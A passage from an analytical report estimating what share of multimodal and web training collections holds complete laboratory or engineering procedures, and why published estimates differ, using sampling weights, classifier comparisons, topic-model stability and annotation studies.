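Such small sets could still be useful for testing a detector. If a detector flagged 370 of the 390 ExpVid videos, its sensitivity would be about 95%, with a Wilson interval of 92% to 97%. This estimate would apply only to professionally filmed and narrated experiments, mostly in biology, chemistry and medicine, with hardly any in engineering. A pupil's phone video of a titration would probably be harder to recognise. Specificity would need a separate test, for example on cooking lessons.

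Both datasets could also help distinguish partial steps from a complete procedure, which is difficult. Cui and colleagues found that published protocols often leave out details that experienced researchers take for granted, so they had such researchers write fuller versions. The published versions could serve as examples of incomplete instructions and the fuller versions as examples of complete ones.

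One ExpVid task is to identify which step is missing from a video. Undergraduates with no biomedical training answered 45.6% of these questions correctly, and the best model tested answered 27.2% correctly. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better, but people should still check the models' judgements.

### How a small collection can dominate a mixture

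Developers rarely sample training collections in proportion to their size. When the MINT-1T team trained a model on the full collection, it drew 50% of the interleaved documents from web pages, 45% from PDFs and 5% from arXiv. PDFs and arXiv papers made up half of these documents, although they are only 2.4% of the collection.

The next table shows how much this could matter. It uses real collection sizes and sampling rates, but assumes that 0.1% of web pages and 5% of PDFs and arXiv papers contain a complete procedure.

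| Source | Documents in collection | With a procedure | Per million documents in training | With a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1,029.4 million | 1.03 million | 500,000 | 500 |
| PDFs | 24.0 million | 1.20 million | 450,000 | 22,500 |
| arXiv papers | 0.87 million | 0.04 million | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 1,054.3 million | 2.27 million (0.22%) | 1,000,000 | 25,500 (2.6%) |

Under these assumptions, PDFs and arXiv papers supply 55% of the procedures in the collection and 98% of those in the training mixture. The overall share of procedures rises about twelvefold, from 0.22% in the collection to 2.6% in the mixture, with no documents added.

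The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed 5%. In the collection, PDFs and arXiv papers would supply most of the procedures only if they contained them about 41 times as often as web pages do. In the training mixture, where each group makes up half of the documents, PDFs and arXiv papers would only need to contain procedures more often than web pages do.

The team used at most 2,048 tokens from each document, including 128 for every image. That is enough for an average web page but only about half of an average PDF and a fifth of an average arXiv paper. If the chance of including the procedure falls in the same proportion, the share in the training mixture drops from 2.6% to about 1.3%, though PDFs and arXiv papers still supply 96% of the procedures.

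Repeating data has a similar effect to sampling it at a higher rate. Lozano and colleagues trained one model on all 24 million BIOMEDICA pairs nine times, and another on a filtered set of 6 million pairs 36 times. A count of the documents in a collection doesn't reflect repetition or sampling rates, so an auditor who wants to know how much technical material a model saw needs both of these for each source, along with the source's technical share.

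In the MINT-1T team's own tests, a model trained on the full mixture scored 41.3% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, compared with 35.2% for one trained only on MINT-1T's web pages. *MINT-1T* highlights gains in science and technology and suggests that the added PDFs and arXiv papers are responsible. MMMU covers subject knowledge in general, so the gain could come from explanations and charts as easily as from procedures.

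## Why the estimates differ

The published shares range from 0.35% to about 30%, and none comes from a direct audit of technical procedures. Researchers made most of these counts for other purposes:

| Collection | Unit | Content counted | Method | Share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4 | Text, averaged over documents | Research; Engineering | Topic model, 30 topics | 1.43%; 2.81% | Proxy for subject |
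| OBELICS | Text, basis unclear | One science topic; five technical topics | Topic model, 200 topics | 0.35%; 2.13% | Proxy for subject |
| OBELICS | Documents | Slides, tables and scans | Hand check of 250 documents | 5% | Proxy for written instructions in images |
| LAION-400M, LAION-5B | Pairs | Technical content | None published | Unknown | None |
| HowTo100M | Clips | School subjects; all technical groups except Crafts | WikiHow categories | 0.45%; 16.2% | Proxy for subject |
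| LAION-BVD | Videos | Education, science and how-to categories | Uploaders' choices | At most about 10% each | Proxy for subject, upper limit |
| Cleaned web text | Tokens | Science, industry and hardware; tutorials | Classifier by Wettig and colleagues | 7.9%; 3.6% | Proxies for subject and format |
| Web text in six formats | Tokens | Pages with a procedure on any subject | Extraction by GPT-4.1, combined with format shares | 15.7% | Proxy for steps |
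| MINT-1T | Documents | PDFs and arXiv papers | Source of the document | 2.4% | Proxy for scientific text |
| OmniCorpus | Images | Structured text | Hand check of 405 images | 22.7% | Proxy for written instructions in images |
| PIN-14M | Text | "Technology and Quality" | Topic model, 20 topics | 12.54% | Proxy for subject |
| *2.5 Years in Class* | Hours | Chemistry and engineering lessons | Search topics | 30% | Proxy for subject |
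| BIOMEDICA | Figures | Tools and materials | Clusters labelled by experts | 1.1% | Proxy for display |

The highest subject shares come from HowTo100M and the teaching videos, whose builders searched for instructional material. The shares in the general web collections are much closer together, differing by less than a factor of four. Research and Engineering make up 4.2% of MMC4, the five technical topics make up 2.1% of OBELICS, and the three broader subjects make up 7.9% of cleaned web text. PIN-14M is an exception, but the name of its largest topic does not describe the content well.

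### The size of each cause

The effect of a cause is easiest to measure when someone has counted the same material in two ways:

| Cause | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Tutorial pages with any sequence of steps (86.9%) or with one that passes a strict filter (24.5%) | 3.6 |
| Choice of categories | OBELICS with seven technical topics (3.20%) or one (0.35%) | 9 |
| Strictness of the classifier | Web pages kept by two filters for mathematics (47.9% or 0.5%) | 96 |
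| Unit | Chemistry in the teaching videos by hours (11.6%) or by training samples (5.2%) | 2.2 |
| Evidence read | Sentences of HowTo100M narration (100%) or only those that match something visible (30%) | 3.3 |
| Selection rules | Science in web text after an educational filter (15.8%) or before it (4.1%) | 3.9 |
| Sampling error | Upper and lower limits for the OBELICS science topic (0.39% and 0.31%) | 1.3 |

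Sampling error is the least important reason the estimates differ. The limits for OBELICS treat each of 100,000 documents as either on the topic or not, which slightly overstates the error. HowTo100M's category shares have no sampling error because the team counted every clip. Only the small hand checks are much less certain. For example, the 5% estimate from 250 OBELICS documents has a range of about 3% to 8%.

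The choice of unit, evidence and selection rules usually changes an estimated share by a factor of two to four, but the difference can be much larger. For example, the share of YouTube material in OmniCorpus is about fifty times as high when counted by images as when counted by documents.

Within one collection, the choice of categories and the quality of the classifier seem to matter most. *Essential-Web v1.0* gives the most extreme example. Essential AI tested different filters on 16,199 pages from 42 web addresses devoted almost entirely to mathematics. Its own subject label caught 98.0% of these pages while keeping 0.5% of all web pages in the sample. A simpler classifier with a low threshold caught 98.5% but kept 47.9% of all pages. With a higher threshold, it kept 3.8% of all pages but caught only 74.6% of the mathematics pages.

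An estimate that half the web is mathematics is easy to recognize as wrong. But if a filter for laboratory methods kept 4% of a collection when the true share was 0.2%, the error would be hard to notice because 4% seems reasonable.

Even carefully built classifiers can label the same documents differently. When Essential AI applied its labels to FineMath 3+, a mathematics dataset that another team had built with its own classifier, only 61.9% of the documents had mathematics as their first or second subject. Physics and economics were common among the rest.

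Finer categories fit the question better, but models apply them less consistently. The best model Essential AI tested agreed with two reference models at an average kappa of 0.92 on broad subjects such as science, 0.86 on narrower ones such as mathematics, and 0.71 on the finest ones, such as algebra. The test was lenient because each page could have two labels and one match counted as agreement.

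### Topic models on a second run

LDA can produce different topics on a second run, but the size of this effect varies a lot between studies:

- *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?* (2016) reports that changing only the order of the input dramatically changed the topics.
- *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, compares a model with reruns from five other random starting points. The overlap between matching topics was about 0.34, measured as shared words divided by all the different words in both lists. Two lists of equal length with that score have about half their words in common.
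- *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes 100 runs on news articles with only seven topics. Lists of 100 top words differed by an average of 0.19, on a scale where 0 means identical lists.

It is also unclear whether OBELICS's 200-topic model is more stable than its 20-topic model. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Reliability of Topic Modeling*, ran LDA 100 times at each of three settings and scored its reliability, with 1 being perfect. The score fell from 0.92 with 20 topics to 0.75 with 100 on consumer complaints, and from 0.69 to 0.57 on artificial text. But *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), which uses a different measure of stability, reports that the random starting point mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200.

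Overlap between the subjects probably matters as well. In the simulations for *Repeatability is not recovery*, LDA recovered the top words almost perfectly when the true topics had no words in common, and did worse when the topics shared words, as chemistry and cookery do.

None of these studies appears to report how much a small topic's share changes between runs, which an auditor would need to know to judge the 0.35% for OBELICS. The 2.13% for five topics probably varies less, because some of the words that leave one technical topic will move to another. Someone could test this by training the OBELICS topic model ten times and adding up the technical topics' shares each time.

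### Agreement on what counts as a procedure

*Extracting Procedural Knowledge from Technical Documents* (2020) points out that a procedure can be made up of smaller procedures. A pump manual that explains how to remove the cover, replace the bearing and refit the cover could therefore be counted as one procedure or three. Counting documents instead of procedures avoids this problem.

Page layout is a poor guide to whether text is a procedure. *Mining Procedures from Technical Support Documents* (2018) reports that, of about 949 lists checked in the support pages for three IBM products, 405 were procedures. Counting every list as a procedure would have given more than twice the true number.

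People also disagree about the details. In *Human Evaluation of Procedural Knowledge Graph Extraction from Text* (2024), 24 people marked the steps, tools and actions in written procedures, eight to each text, and showed no significant agreement. In *Towards Flow Graph Prediction of Open-Domain Procedural Texts* (2023), which used WikiHow articles, annotators agreed on 90% of the labels for individual elements but only 57% of the links between them. Those links matter for the highest level of content, because a reader has to know which earlier result each step depends on.

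Chang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately on whether a procedure had a critical failure (an alpha of 0.59), but much less on where the first failure occurred (0.31). GPT-5 matched the majority's verdict on 83% of the procedures, while each person matched the other annotators on 85% to 88%. A model may therefore be nearly as consistent as a person, at least on everyday instructions.

### From a subject share to complete procedures

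A broad subject share and a very low share of complete procedures can both be correct. This calculation starts from the 7.9% for web text and narrows it in three steps. Every percentage marked "assumed" is a guess:

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on science, industry or hardware | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | Classifier |
| Part of this on laboratory or engineering subjects | 25% | 40% | 60% | Assumed |
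| Part of that which explains any steps | 4% | 16% | 30% | Assumed |
| Part of that which is a complete procedure | 10% | 30% | 60% | Assumed |
| Share that is a complete technical procedure | 0.008% | 0.15% | 0.85% | Result |
| Number in 141 million pages | 11,000 | 210,000 | 1.2 million | Result |

Two of the assumptions have some support. The 4% is close to the share of web text that is in tutorials, and the 16% is close to the share on pages that contain any procedure. But technical pages could easily differ from the average, and there is no comparable figure for the share of procedures that are complete.

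Under the first assumption, laboratory and engineering subjects make up 2.0% to 4.7% of the text. The OBELICS figure of 2.13% and the MMC4 figure of 4.2% are both in this range, so the estimates for the three collections are consistent with each other. Complete procedures could still make up a much smaller share.

The high result is more than 100 times the low one, but the three guesses are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. If their errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about 0.02% to 0.4%, which is still a seventeenfold difference. Most of that difference comes from the last two assumptions, about steps and completeness. Labelling a few thousand pages for both would narrow the range a lot, while a better subject classifier would hardly change it.

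The calculation also assumes that a share of text equals the same share of pages, and that illustrated pages resemble other web pages. OBELICS deletes list items, so the figure for OBELICS could be well below the middle estimate.

### Small shares and large amounts

Some people might consider a share of 0.15% too small to matter. Others might point out that 0.15% of 141 million pages is 210,000 pages, or that one in 10,000 of the videos Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded would be 8,000. Both groups accept the same numbers but disagree about how much a model learns from rare examples, how often those examples recur, and whether the model could learn the same thing elsewhere.

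Developers often change the mix of the collection before training on it, so a share that is negligible in the collection may not be negligible in training. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on random mixtures of subjects, did the same for page formats, and used the results to predict which mixtures would give the best scores on two standard tests. The predicted mixtures raised science from 4.1% to 25.5% of the text and tutorials from 3.6% to 20.3%, but cut industrial text from 1.7% to 0.9%. A developer who followed them might therefore train on more school chemistry and less machine repair.

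Models would also have to learn very little from something they see only once or twice. Chang and colleagues tested this with two language models that had finished their main training. They trained both on another 10 billion tokens, in which chosen web pages appeared between zero and ten times, and then asked for the procedures from those pages. The scores are the share of answers without a critical failure:

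| Times the page appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| Model with 32 billion parameters | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

One appearance raised the larger model's score by six points, and further appearances added nothing, although both models became much better at predicting the pages' exact wording. Each column covers about 2,700 procedures, so differences of less than two or three points could be chance. The results partly support both views. A single example can help, but the larger model answered a third of the questions acceptably without seeing the page at this stage, so most of its ability came from other material.

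The number of different procedures may matter more than the number of copies. This weakens any argument based on adding up collections, because they overlap and contain many duplicates. If five collections each contain the same titration lesson, a model trained on all of them gets five copies of one procedure.

The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because they removed 5% to 9% of the documents, far more than could plausibly contain complete technical procedures.

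The best argument for treating the share as negligible is that text collections are much larger. *Essential-Web v1.0* covers 23.6 billion pages, about 170 times as many as OBELICS. At the middle estimate of 0.15%, it would contain some 36 million complete technical procedures. If a model were trained on both, less than 1% of its written procedures would come from OBELICS, so the main thing OBELICS could add is the pictures. They might matter a great deal for tasks that depend on seeing a colour change or the position of a part, and very little for tasks that words describe well. Chang and colleagues tested only text. To measure what the pictures add, someone could train one model on illustrated procedures and another on the same pages without the images, then test both on each kind of task.
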